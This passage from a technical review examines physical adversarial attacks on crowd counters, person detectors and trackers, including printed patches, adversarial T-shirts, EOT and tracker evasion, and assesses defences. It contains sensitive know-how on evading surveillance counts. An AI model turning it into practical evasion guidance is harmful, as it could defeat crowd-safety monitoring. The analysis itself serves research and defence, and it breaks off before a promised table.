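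All the triggers in the study were digital. The experimenters blended image files of rain, snow and light into other images, and used the same picture of rain for training and testing. Sun and colleagues believe that natural effects would be easy to simulate in the real world, but they did not test this, and their results give some reason for doubt. An object small enough to carry into a square would resemble the small triggers that failed. Real rain covers the whole scene, but its pattern keeps changing and the attacker cannot control when it falls. If real rain did set off the backdoor, every shower would make the counts plainly wrong, and the operator could soon notice.

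## Photographs of printed patches in real crowds

Wu et al. and Liu et al. also printed some of their patches and photographed them in public places. These seem to be the only published physical tests on crowd counters. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang et al., 2022) surveys more than 150 papers, and only one of the 46 attacks in its main table, PAP, targets a crowd counter. CrowdGen, which Anisha et al. published in March 2026, is digital only.

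### What a pattern loses on the way to the camera

Wei and colleagues divide a physical attack into four steps. The attacker computes a pattern and then turns it into an object. A camera captures the object, and the model processes the picture. A digital test skips making the object and capturing it on camera, both of which alter the pattern.

*DOEPatch* (2023) compares the hues in a patch's image file with those in a photograph of the printed patch, and finds that the printer could not reproduce some of them accurately. The light in the scene changes the colours further, and dim light reduces the contrast between neighbouring parts of the patch. A flat patch also looks narrower as it turns away from the camera, and at 60 degrees it appears half as wide.

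The farther a printed patch is from the camera, the less of its detail the photograph captures. If a pattern designed at 81×81 pixels fills only 20×20 pixels of the photograph, each pixel in the photograph averages about sixteen pixels of the design, and a fine black-and-white texture comes out grey. Blur from movement or poor focus has a similar effect. Surveillance video is also usually compressed, which discards fine detail to save space.

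### Designing for many views at once

The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, or EOT, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. "Expectation" here is the mathematical term for an average weighted by probability. The attacker first decides what might happen to the pattern between file and camera, such as rotation, shrinking or a change in brightness. At each step of the search, the software draws some of these changes at random, applies them to the pattern, and adjusts the pattern to work better on average. For a crowd counter f and a true density map D, the attacker chooses

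δ to maximise the average of ‖f(x′ₜ) − D‖² over changes t drawn from T,

where T is the range of possible changes and x′ₜ is the picture with the altered pattern t(δ) in it.

An invented example shows how this affects the choice of pattern. The entries are the phantom people that each pattern adds to the count.

| | Facing the camera | Turned 45° | Half the size | Dim light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
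| Pattern A | 400 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 120 |
| Pattern B | 200 | 150 | 100 | 150 | 150 |

An attacker who tested only the first view would choose A. EOT selects B, which is half as strong in the best view but keeps most of its effect in the others.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to a category. They altered 1,000 pictures to make the classifier assign each one to a randomly chosen wrong category, then simulated 1,000 changes of size, angle, position, brightness and noise for each. On average, the classifier chose that category 96.4% of the time. They then made two solid objects and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled a toy turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a baseball an espresso in 59. It correctly identified ordinary copies of both objects every time.

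Those results show that attacks made with EOT can work in real photographs, though two objects are too few to tell how often. Athalye and colleagues also note that the simulated changes only approximate real conditions, and that a wider range of changes generally requires a stronger alteration. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), adapting a patch to printing and varied viewing conditions always makes it less effective.

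Simulation can also make a patch look better than it is. Yuan and Zhang (*AdvScene*, 2026) built three-dimensional computer models of real places, put patches into them and rendered the result from new viewpoints. Across seven real scenes, the overall success rates were 99.3% consistent with those from matching photographs, compared with 93.5% for the usual method of distorting a patch and pasting it onto a flat picture. Pasting was most misleading at close range and steep angles, where it predicted high success but the real patch almost never worked. A pasted patch can still face the camera when a real one would be nearly edge-on.

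In their larger set of scenes, Yuan and Zhang found that patches often stopped working outside a narrow range of viewpoints and distances. EOT with realistic geometry widened that range, while adjustments for printable colours and smoothness had little effect on it. They studied classifiers and object detectors, for which a patch either succeeds or fails. A density map changes by degree, so a patch that has lost half its strength might still add many people to the count. Degraded patches may therefore work better against crowd counters than against classifiers and detectors, but nobody has measured this.

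Beyond moving, turning or rescaling the pattern, neither crowd-counting paper describes simulating physical conditions such as printed colours, changing light, perspective or blur. The photographs in both papers therefore show how lightly prepared patches perform, and more careful preparation might produce stronger results.

### APAM in a shopping mall

Wu and colleagues put a printed APAM patch in a large shopping mall, took a group of photographs and ran five counters on them. They measured the result as

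error rate = |count with patch − normal count| / normal count × 100%.

The "normal count" is the counter's ordinary output, not the number of people present. The last column of the table converts each error rate into a multiple of that output.

| Counter | Error rate | Direction | Count with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRNet | 526.2% | up | 6.3 times normal |
| CAN | 982.9% | up | 10.8 times normal |
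| DA-Net | 252.2% | up | 3.5 times normal |
| MCNN | 100% | down | zero |
| CMTL | 76.9% | down | 0.23 times normal |

As percentages, the increases are far larger than anything APAM achieved in the digital tests, where even the largest patch gave CSRNet an error of only about 92% of the average crowd. A smaller crowd in the mall is a more likely reason than printing, which is unlikely to have strengthened the patch. An extra 200 phantom people are 40% of a crowd of 500 but 500% of a crowd of 40. The patch was also large in the picture. Wu and colleagues put its area at less than 6%, and a square that covers 6% of an ordinary 4:3 photograph is more than a quarter as tall as the photograph.

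The attack aimed at ten times the true count, yet two counters' estimates fell towards zero. Wu and colleagues attribute this to physical factors such as light, size and location, and still regard the attack as successful because the error rate is high. But the physical conditions were presumably the same for all five counters, so they cannot alone explain why three estimates rose and two fell. The difference may arise because CSRNet, CAN and DA-Net, whose estimates rose, were the substitutes in the digital tests, while MCNN and CMTL were not. A patch might push estimates in the intended direction on the counters it was designed on and only disrupt the others, but this is a guess, since the paper does not specify which patch the team printed.

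The difference matters to an attacker because someone trying to set off an overcrowding alarm would instead have caused MCNN to count no one in the mall. The test is evidence that a printed patch can disrupt a count, but not that an attacker can control it.

MCNN's count of zero is also odd, because a patch has limited reach and MCNN should still have counted people on the far side of the mall. Perhaps only a few people were in view, all close to the patch. MCNN's normal count may also have been very low, since a fall from four people to none is still a fall of 100%. Or something in the photographs other than the patch may have disrupted the count. An ordinary poster of the same size would have been a useful control, because busy textures can confuse a crowd counter without any optimisation. Wu and colleagues did test random patches, but they don't mention such a comparison in their account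 of the mall test.

They also do not say how many photographs they took, or whether each percentage is an average or comes from a single picture. They call the physical evaluation "somewhat weak" because they designed the patch mainly for digital use and because light, viewing angle and people's behaviour raise separate problems. That seems fair. Shoppers moving about between photographs are unlikely to explain a sixfold or tenfold increase, but the exact percentages mean little.

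### PAP in 110 phone photographs

Liu and colleagues tested a wider range of conditions. They designed one PAP patch on CSRNet, printed it at widths from 5 to 40 cm, and took 110 photographs with a phone from 1 to 5 m away, in places including schools, cafes and subway stations. They varied the viewing angle, camera height, patch shape and light, down to dusk and darkness, and the scenes ranged from having no people to being very congested. They then ran DM-Count, a counter they had not used to design the patch, and measured an MAE of 135.4 people per photograph and an RMSE of 178.9.

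This is better evidence than the mall test, because the number of photographs is known and the patch had to transfer to another model. But DM-Count was a favourable target. In the digital tests, the CSRNet patch worked well on DM-Count but hardly at all on SASNet, so a physical test on SASNet might have shown almost no effect.

How much of the 135.4 the patch caused is unknown, because neither the main text nor the six appendices give DM-Count's clean error on the same scenes. Its clean error elsewhere in the paper varies enormously:

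| Pictures without a patch | DM-Count's MAE |
|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech Part B (street scenes) | 7.3 |
| Pictures with no people | 10.2 |
| Densely arranged objects that resemble a crowd | 42.3 |
| ShanghaiTech Part A (web photographs) | 58.2 |
| Rain, snow, haze and other bad weather | 239.2 |

The patch caused nearly all of the error if the phone photographs were like the street scenes, but much less if many of the photographs were dark or crowded enough for DM-Count to miscount anyway. Photographing each scene with and without the patch would have shown which was true.

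Liu and colleagues do not report the direction of the errors either. They say their physical experiments used the version of the attack that raises the count, so most of the large errors were probably overcounts. An error of 135 in a cafe with 30 customers must be an overcount, because an undercount could not exceed 30. This reasoning does not extend to the very congested scenes.

There is no breakdown by distance, angle, light or size of patch, but the two averages give a hint of how much the errors varied. The square of the RMSE equals the square of the MAE plus the variance of the individual error sizes, so their standard deviation, a measure of spread, was

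√(178.9² − 135.4²) = 117 people.

That is 86% of the average error. In the digital test with the same pair of counters, the same calculation gives 86 people, or 35% of the average, so the physical results were much less even. If half of the photographs had errors of about 18 people and the other half about 252, the MAE and RMSE would match those reported. Differences between the crowds in the phone photographs may account for some of the spread, but the figures are also compatible with a patch that worked well in some conditions and hardly at all in others, as Yuan and Zhang found with other kinds of model.

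### From a phone to a fixed camera

A surveillance camera that counts a crowd is usually much farther away than 5 m. Two objects fill the same angle of view if their ratios of width to distance are equal, so a patch 30 m away would need to be 2.4 m wide to match a 40 cm patch at 5 m. The table shows the same calculation for the other limits of the phone test.

| Patch in the phone test | Width ÷ distance | Equivalent width at 15 m | Equivalent width at 30 m |
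|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm at 5 m | 0.01 | 15 cm | 30 cm |
| 5 cm at 1 m | 0.05 | 75 cm | 1.5 m |
| 40 cm at 5 m | 0.08 | 1.2 m | 2.4 m |
| 40 cm at 1 m | 0.40 | 6 m | 12 m |

The missing breakdown matters most here because an average over all 110 photographs doesn't show which conditions produced the error. If patches in the first row produced large errors, an object the size of a sheet of paper might affect a camera across a square. If most of the error came from conditions like those in the last row, the equivalent object would be as wide as a building.

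The number of pixels a patch fills also depends on the camera. Suppose a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers 60 m of ground at a distance of 30 m. A 2.4 m patch then fills about 77 pixels across, close to the 81 used in the main digital tests, but a 40 cm patch fills only 13. Liu and colleagues did not test patches that small. When they reduced the side of their digital patches from 81 to 40 pixels, BL's error fell from 1,091 to 196 and DM-Count's from 751 to 145, each under a patch designed on that model. Wu and colleagues produced large errors with patches of 20×20 pixels, but they optimised a separate patch for each picture and pasted it in without degrading it.

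A hand-held phone also makes it easy to put the patch closer to the lens than the crowd is. At 1 m, a 40 cm patch looks as wide as a 4 m object at 10 m, so it can appear much larger than the people in the background. When a high camera looks down on a square, a patch in the middle of the crowd is about as far away as the people around it. A head is roughly 15 to 20 cm across, so a 40 cm patch looks only two or three heads wide. An upright poster also looks shorter from above, appearing half its real height when viewed at 60 degrees below the horizontal. Liu and colleagues included some views from above but gave no separate results for them.

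Short distances are common in research on other models too. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that 24 cm patches worked better at 1 to 1.5 m. A patch would have to be 4.8 m wide to look as large at 30 m as these do at 1.5 m. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* criticizes many studies for measuring success mainly on image files and offering only limited, qualitative evidence from the real world.

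### Video, several cameras and commercial software

Together, the photographs make it very likely that a printed pattern can still raise the count of a density-map counter after a camera has captured it at short range. But both teams analysed still pictures, while an operator's software usually processes video and may smooth the counts over time. If five successive readings are 40, 42, 250, 41 and 39, their median is 41 despite the outlier, so a patch that somebody carries past the camera might not change the reported figure. A poster that stays in place would raise every reading, and so the median too. Neither team tested the effect of smoothing.

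Using several cameras would also make the attacker's task harder. A second camera would view the patch from another angle and distance, possibly outside the range in which it works, and the two counts would then differ. Liu and colleagues list unsolved problems in using patches to protect crowds from surveillance, including covering all observation locations and making a patch natural enough to escape notice. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they call their printed patches "quite natural".

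All the counters in these tests were research models that sum a density map to get a count. A commercial product may use a different network and different training images, or count detected boxes or points instead. Patches transfer unevenly even between published density-map counters, so an error on DM-Count is a poor predictor of the error of a product whose design is secret.

The photographs give even less support to the idea that a patch can hide a crowd. Neither team reports a physical test of a patch designed to lower the count, and Liu and colleagues' undercount patches had only a small effect on image files. The drops in the count at the mall came from a patch designed to raise it. Most physical research on hiding people from camera systems concerns person detectors, and it usually aims to hide one person at a time.

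## Tests with people walking past person detectors and trackers

If an entrance counter combines a person detector with a tracker, it undercounts by one for each person the detector never finds. Researchers have studied hiding people from detectors far more than attacking crowd counters. The main table in the survey by Wei and colleagues lists nine attacks on person detectors and one on a crowd counter. But nearly all the results are success rates per picture, while a tracker uses many pictures of the same person.

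### How a confidence score becomes a box

Most of the early tests used YOLOv2, a detector that processes the whole picture in one pass. It divides the picture into cells of 32 by 32 pixels and predicts five boxes per cell, so a picture of 416 by 416 pixels yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes. Each box has an objectness score, which estimates how likely it is to contain any object, and a score for each class of object, such as person, dog or teddy bear. The software uses these scores to calculate a confidence for "person" and discards every candidate below a chosen threshold.

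Several candidates usually overlap the same person, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps only the most confident one and deletes the duplicates. In this invented example, four candidates cover one person and the threshold is 0.7.

| Candidate | Ordinary clothes | Pattern that lowers only the best score | Pattern that lowers all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
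| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Boxes in the output | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first pattern fails because candidate B takes over from A. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) explain in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that an attack has to suppress every candidate that overlaps the person, often hundreds or thousands of them. They consider this much harder than fooling a classifier, which gives one answer per picture.

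The second pattern removes the person from the count, although the best candidate box still scores 0.66. An operator could recover the box by lowering the threshold to 0.6, but this would cause more false alarms. A success rate therefore depends on both the pattern and the threshold, which the studies below set in different ways.

### From a held board to a T-shirt

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) wrote that, as far as they knew, they were the first to try this kind of attack on people, who vary in appearance far more than the stop signs attacked in earlier work. They optimised a patch against YOLOv2, to be held in front of the body on a board about 40 cm square. In the digital test, with a threshold of 0.4, YOLOv2 found only 26% of the people it had found without the patch. It still found 87% with a patch of random noise, so covering part of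 the body explains a small share of the loss.

That patch lowered the objectness score. A patch that lowered only the "person" score worked much less well, and the detector still found 78% of the people. One patch designed to lower both scores came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector tended to report a teddy bear. Thys and colleagues note that such a patch is less likely to transfer to a detector trained on data without teddy bears.

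In the physical test, they filmed people holding a printed patch. They judged that it worked "quite well" when held in the right position, but they give no success rate, number of frames or distances. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design that first proposes regions of the picture and then classifies them. The study demonstrates that the attack is possible, but its only measurements are the digital figures.

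A T-shirt is harder to use than a board because it folds as the wearer moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured these folds on video and included them in expectation over transformation, a method that optimises a pattern for many simulated views at once. They filmed 24 test videos, totalling 928 frames, in which two or three people walked past a phone and one wore the shirt. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and found the person in ordinary clothes. This is a good control because it excludes frames in which the detector failed for some other reason.

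| Success rate per frame | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Digital test | 74% | 61% |
| Physical test, overall | 57% | 47% |
| – indoors | 64% | 50% |
| – outdoors | 47% | 42% |
| – places and people not used in the design | 59% | 48% |
| Physical test, T-shirt with a pattern made by Thys and colleagues' method | 18% | 14% |

Xu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7, where both detectors found more than 97% of people in ordinary clothes. With Thys and colleagues' threshold of 0.4, some of these successes would probably count as failures. The shirt worked well up to about 4 m from the camera and 20 degrees from straight ahead. At 30 degrees the success rate fell sharply, and beyond 7 m the camera no longer captured the pattern clearly. The success rate was 32% when the wearer sat down. Even in the digital test, a shirt designed to fool one detector fooled the other in only 10% to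 13% of frames.

Movement probably also makes an attack less effective. The clothing in *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in up to 100% of physical tests when the person stood still and up to 77% when the person moved.

Wu, Lim and colleagues (not the team behind APAM) tested a wider range of detectors. They measured average precision, or AP, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more people and draws fewer wrong boxes. It averages over all thresholds, so it does not depend on choosing one. These are some of their digital results:

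| What covers part of the body | AP of YOLOv2 | AP of Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.6 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey patch | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| Patch designed on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 21.5 |
| Patch designed on Faster R-CNN | 22.6 | 23.5 |

On image files, the patch designed on YOLOv2 transferred well, doing slightly more damage to Faster R-CNN than that detector's own patch, although a plain grey patch did about half as much. Wu, Lim and colleagues found that patches designed on Faster R-CNN were not very effective against YOLO detectors. The one in the table left YOLOv2 with about twice the AP that YOLOv2's own patch did, and one designed on another version of Faster R-CNN left it with 37.9. Patches designed on YOLOv2 transferred much less well to Faster R-CNN once printed. Wu, Lim and colleagues took 630 photographs of people with posters at 15 locations, and 360 of a person in printed shirts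 or ordinary clothes at ten. Shirts designed on YOLOv2 hid the wearer from that detector about half the time and did not transfer well to the others. Posters reduced the accuracy of the Faster R-CNN version in the table only a little. A poster held upside down also performed poorly, which suggests that the pattern exploited something specific in the detector and did not merely cover or distract.

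Wu, Lim and colleagues photographed small printed images of people "dressed" in printed patches to find out why printing weakened the attack. These patches were flat and faithful copies, yet they did only slightly better than the large posters. The researchers conclude that most of the loss happens inside the camera, through pixelation, compression and other processing. A result from a phone camera may therefore not hold for a surveillance camera that compresses its video heavily.

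The two teams got different results when they accounted for folds in the shirt design. Xu and colleagues' success rate against YOLOv2 rose from 37% to 57% when they included folds. Wu, Lim and colleagues found that simulated folds made their shirts worse, which they attribute to the harder optimisation. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues took their folds from video of real shirts, while Wu, Lim and colleagues generated random ones.

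Wu, Lim and colleagues recorded a "partial success" when the detector drew a box around less than half of the person, but a counter would still add one for that box. They also observed that when a detector found someone wearing one of the shirts, it tended to draw several fragmented boxes. A counter that adds up boxes might then count the wearer two or three times, so the shirt could raise the total instead of lowering it.

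### Covering the whole garment

A single patch works only while it faces the camera. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, designed a repeating texture for whole garments, so that any part the camera captures has some effect. Three people wore each garment and turned slowly in a circle 2 m from a camera, once indoors and once outdoors, giving 192 frames per garment. The success rate is averaged over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Each row of the table is a texture designed on one detector, and each column is a detector used to test it.

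| Designed on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| YOLOv3 | 52% | 70% | 1% | 4% | 45% |
| Faster R-CNN | 62% | 24% | 93% | 85% | 90% |
| Mask R-CNN | 55% | 36% | 87% | 86% | 84% |

Random colours in place of the texture succeeded in 9% of cases against YOLOv2 and never against the other three detectors the team tried them on. A texture designed on Faster R-CNN had some effect on every detector, but one designed on YOLOv2 had no measurable effect on Faster R-CNN. Transfer was also uneven in Wu, Lim and colleagues' digital test, but in the opposite direction, with YOLOv2 patches badly degrading Faster R-CNN's performance.

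For the YOLOv3 tests, Hu, Huang and colleagues halved the size of the pictures before running the detector, which an attacker could not do. YOLOv3 has separate branches for people of different apparent sizes, and the people in the videos were the wrong size for the branch that the texture mostly affected. An operator's software would process the pictures at its usual size, and a person's apparent size would change with every step towards the camera.

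The texture designed on YOLOv2 had a success rate against that detector of 79% at 1.6 m and 26% at 7 m. The rate also varied with the direction the wearer faced. It was close to 100% from the front and from behind, and lower from the side, where the camera captured less of the cloth.

These textures are very conspicuous. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) made one that looks like ordinary camouflage clothing. They optimised it on computer models of moving people in a T-shirt and trousers. It hid its wearer from Faster R-CNN in 99% of digital tests and 86% of physical ones. Without the simulated movement of the cloth, the physical rate was 19%, and random camouflage had no effect. In a survey of 93 people, the clothes scored 4.9 out of 7 for naturalness, compared with 5.1 and 6.1 for two ordinary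 patterns. The texture transferred well to Mask R-CNN (92%), which is closely related to Faster R-CNN, but poorly to YOLOv3 (23%).

Hu, Chu and colleagues also found a flaw in how earlier studies, including their own group's, had measured success. Under the usual rule, a person counts as detected only if a box overlaps their true outline by at least 0.5, where overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a person fills 10,000 pixels and the detector draws a box of 25,000 pixels around them. The overlap is 10,000 / 25,000 = 0.4, so the attack is recorded as a success, even though a crowd counter would still include that person. The next table shows how much the choice of rule changes digital success rates against Faster R-CNN.

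| Minimum overlap for a detection | 2022 texture | 2023 camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 99.5% |
| 0.3 | 87% | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 99.2% |
| 0.01 | 1.4% | 95% |

By the strictest measure, the 2022 texture hid almost nobody from Faster R-CNN in this test. The detector found the people but drew boxes of the wrong size. Hu, Huang and colleagues used the 0.5 rule for their physical tests, so the 93% in the transfer table may be far too high for a people-counting system. The camouflage results are more convincing because they hardly change with the rule. Hu, Chu and colleagues used 0.1 for their other results, including the physical ones.

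### Distance, cameras and newer detectors

The distances at which these attacks worked agree fairly well across studies. Xu and colleagues' shirt worked up to about 4 m, the 2022 texture had lost two thirds of its effect by 7 m, and Hu, Chu and colleagues report success rates above 61.5% at less than 4 m. Those distances are enough for some doorways but not for a camera on the far side of a station hall. Hu, Huang and colleagues filmed from a height of 1.38 m, about chest height for an adult. A camera above a door captures mostly heads and shoulders, so a pattern on the front of a shirt fills much less of its picture.

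None of the detectors in these tests is more recent than 2021. In their survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) list work from 2024 on evading detectors at all distances and on attacks that do not depend on the type of camera. They conclude that success with one camera or at one distance cannot support strong claims about real use. The small pedestrian patches from 2026 mentioned earlier also worked better at close range. The survey gives no success rates, so it does not show whether clothing works better or worse against current detectors.

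Dela Cruz and colleagues group the tests that an attack should pass into five stages: digital tests on one model, short-range physical tests in a laboratory, tests with different distances and cameras, tests on whole video sequences with a tracker, and tests on systems that combine ordinary and thermal cameras. They find that most papers cover the early stages and far fewer cover all five. The clothing studies above reach the second stage and part of the third, and none reports how a tracker responds.

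### Thermal cameras and light

A thermal camera forms its picture from heat, so a pattern of printed colours has little effect on it, but researchers have hidden people from thermal detectors in physical tests since 2021. According to a survey by Dela Cruz and colleagues, a single patch worked on both visible-light and infrared detectors in physical tests in 2023, a patch published in 2025 transferred better between detectors, and clothing published in 2026 lets the wearer choose when to switch the effect on. Adding a thermal camera therefore does not make hiding impossible. The survey gives no success rates or distances for these attacks, so it does not show how much harder a second type of sensor makes them.

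Wei and colleagues list five attacks that use projected light or shadow, all published between 2020 and 2022. These targeted face recognition, road-sign detection and general image classification, not person detectors or crowd counters.

### Why missed frames seldom change a tracked count

A tracker predicts where each person should be in the next frame and looks for a detection box there. If it finds none, it normally keeps the person's identity for a while. Someone detected in frames 1 to 4, missed in frame 5 and detected again in frame 6 therefore keeps the same identity and is counted once.

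To vanish from the count, the wearer has to go undetected for nearly the whole walk. Suppose that the detector finds the wearer in each frame with probability 0.4, so that the success rate of the clothing is 60%, a little above what Xu and colleagues measured. The wearer is in view for ten frames, and one detection is enough for the counter. If the frames are independent, the chance of a complete miss is

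0.6¹⁰ = 0.006, or about 0.6%.

Xu and colleagues' videos had about 39 test frames each. The attack had a success rate of 57%, so the detector would still have found the wearer in about 17 frames per video on average.

Real frames are not independent, because two frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same pose, distance and light. Holding the average miss rate at 60% while varying how the misses are spread over many walks shows how much this matters.

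| How the misses are spread | Chance of a complete miss in ten frames |
|---|---|
| 60% in every frame of every walk, independently | 0.6% |
| 90% per frame in half of the walks, 30% in the other half | 17% |
| All frames in 60% of the walks, none in the others | 60% |

With the same success rate per frame, an attack could therefore change the count almost never or more often than not. Hu, Huang and colleagues' results by viewing direction suggest that misses come in runs of consecutive frames. A person walking straight towards the camera keeps the front of the garment in view, and the front is one of the directions from which the detector almost always failed at 2 m.

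The rule for starting a track also matters. Some trackers wait for several detections, since a single one could be a reflection or a brief false alarm. If frames are independent and the detection probability is 0.4, a tracker that needs any three detections in ten frames misses the wearer 17% of the time, while one that needs three in a row misses the wearer 69% of the time. A setting that protects against false alarms can therefore make hiding much easier, at least on a short walk, though the chance of escaping the three-in-a-row rule drops to about 28% over thirty frames.

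The clothing works less well at a distance. In Hu, Huang and colleagues' test, the detector found the wearer in about three quarters of cases at 7 m but in only a fifth at 1.6 m. A tracker would probably assign an identity to somebody approaching from the far end of a corridor long before the clothing begins to work, then lose that person near the camera. The effect on the count depends on when the counter adds a person. If it does so as soon as a new identity appears, it counts the wearer before the clothing takes effect. If it waits until a track crosses a line across the doorway, it misses a wearer whose track ends a metre before the line. A test of people walking past a complete counting system could measure this effect directly, but all of these clothing studies tested only the detector.

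### Attacks on the tracker

A tracker can fail even when the detector finds everyone, because it must also match each box in the current frame to a person in the previous one, and an attacker can target that step. In their survey, Dela Cruz and colleagues describe a shift in research since about 2021 from hiding people in single frames to corrupting their identities over time. Most of the attacks on multi-person trackers that they list work on image files. They single out PapMOT, published in 2024, as the work that brought printed patches to this problem. PapMOT attacks the matching step in surveillance video, but the survey does not report how many false identities it created or in how many videos.

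Even if it did, the number of identity switches would not give the error in the count, as two people walking side by side with identities 1 and 2 show:

| What goes wrong | Identities used | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2 | 2 |
| The two people swap identities | 1, 2 | 2 |
| The first person loses identity 1 and receives a new one | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| The first person loses identity 1, and both get new ones after a further gap | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
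| The second person arrives late and inherits identity 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping two people's identities would disrupt tracking of an individual through a building but would not change the total count. The count rises when the tracker assigns a new identity to someone it has already counted, and falls when it assigns an existing identity to a new person. An attacker who wanted to change the count would need to control which of these errors occurs, and Dela Cruz and colleagues do not discuss that aim.

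Clothing that evades detection only some of the time can also cause double counting. Suppose a tracker drops an identity after six consecutive frames without a detection box. If the detector misses the wearer in 60% of frames, independently, the probability that it misses all six frames in any given run is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. Such a gap is quite likely during a long walk past the camera, and the tracker then counts the wearer as a new person. Clothing with the partial success rates measured outdoors could therefore cause an overcount at least as often as the undercount the wearer wanted.

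### From one wearer to a crowd

For a count taken from a single picture, the effect of adversarial clothing is easy to estimate. The proportion missing from the count is the share of people who wear it multiplied by the chance that the detector misses each of them. With ten wearers among 200 people and a miss rate of 60%,

(10 / 200) × 0.6 = 0.03,

so the count falls by six people, or 3%. To lower it by 20%, 67 of the 200 would have to wear the clothing. In a tracked count with ten independent frames per person, the expected loss from ten wearers is 10 × 0.006 = 0.06 of a person.

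An operator would hardly notice if the count for a crowd dropped by six. In the Hajj videos, the box-based model made far larger errors on crowds of this size without any attack. People in a dense crowd also hide one another's clothes, so the pattern would often be out of sight, and the detector would miss some of the wearers even without it. But Xu and colleagues found that their shirt worked in 54% of frames at a busy crossroads, so a moderately crowded scene doesn't reliably prevent the attack.

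The error can matter more where a building's occupancy is calculated as entries minus exits. If the detector misses six people on the way in but counts them on the way out, the displayed occupancy is six too low while they are inside and stays that way after they have gone, until somebody resets it. If this happens with one group every hour, the small errors add up to a large one by the evening.

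Two other kinds of attack don't need a garment for each hidden person, but the evidence for them comes from image files. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a patch placed anywhere in the picture, without touching the people or objects, cut a YOLO detector's mean average precision (AP averaged over all object classes) from 65.7% to 0.02%. Wu, Lim and colleagues list this patch among the purely digital attacks. If a printed version worked on a camera, one poster could bring a count of detection boxes close to zero, an error as severe as the one an overcount patch can cause by inflating a density map.

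The other kind of attack produces boxes where nobody is standing, for instance by interfering with the step that deletes duplicates. Dela Cruz and colleagues mention that such attacks can flood a system with "ghost" detections. Box counters, like point-based ones, have a maximum count. YOLOv2 cannot report more than its 845 candidates for a picture of 416 by 416 pixels, but even a small fraction of that would be a very large overcount at a doorway where three people are waiting.

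## Which defences have been tested, and how well they work

An attacker who knows about a defence can design patches to get around it, so a defence that stops existing patches may fail against new ones. The most informative tests therefore let the attacker adapt to the defence. For crowd counters, researchers have tested training on partly hidden pictures, training on patches, a check based on depth, and a mathematical guarantee against faint changes. Researchers working on person detectors have also tested software that finds patches and covers them up.

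### Hiding most of the picture

Wu and colleagues, who designed the APAM attack, also proposed a defence called randomised ablation. The software keeps k random pixels of a picture (45 in the main experiments) and replaces the rest with a neutral value, and the developer retrains the counter on the result. Because a patch covers only a small part of the picture, the 45 pixels often include none of it. In those cases the counter receives the same input as it would without the patch, so the patch cannot change the count.

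If the patch covers n of the picture's d pixels, the chance that all k chosen pixels miss it is about

(1 − n/d)ᵏ.

Wu and colleagues give a probability of 0.66 for an 81×81 patch (6,561 pixels), which implies an image of about 717,000 pixels. But they also say the patch covers 1.25% of the image, which implies about 525,000 pixels and a probability of 0.57. The calculations below use the larger image size because it reproduces all four of their published probabilities.

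| Patch | Chance of missing it, as published (717,000 pixels) | Chance from the stated share of the picture (525,000 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 20×20 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 40×40 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 81×81 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 163×163 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Wu and colleagues call this a certified defence. A certificate normally proves that no attack within a stated limit can change a model's output by more than a stated amount. Their theorem instead bounds the chance of sampling the patch. With an 81×81 patch, at least one of the 45 sampled pixels comes from the patch in 34% of draws, and in those cases the theorem does not limit the error in the count. Wu and colleagues find it reassuring that all 45 pixels are very unlikely to come from the patch (a chance of about 2 in 10⁹²), but a single patch pixel might be enough to mislead a counter that uses only 45.

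Bounding the count would take a further step, such as making many random draws, counting the people in each and reporting the median. An 81×81 patch would affect only about 34% of the draws, so the median would stay between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the counts from the clean picture. This would not work for a 163×163 patch, which would affect most of the draws.

The results also suggest that the counters received far more than 45 pixels in the tests. On pictures that average 501 people, 45 pixels is less than one for every ten people, yet CSRNet's clean error rose only from 68 to 75. A 20×20 patch should affect only about one draw in 40, but it raised the retrained CAN's average error from 74 to 275, which would require about 8,000 phantom people in each affected picture. Raising the number of pixels, k, from 45 to 200 cuts the chance that a draw misses an 81×81 patch from 66% to 16%,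 but MCNN's error under attack rose only from 253 to 262.

Wu and colleagues most likely hid pixels during retraining and then tested the counters on whole pictures. In that case, the theorem would not apply to the results, because a whole picture always includes the patch. It would then be fairer to treat randomised ablation as a training method and judge it by its measured errors. The next table gives the MAE on Part A of ShanghaiTech, with the attacked figures for white-box APAM patches of 81×81 pixels.

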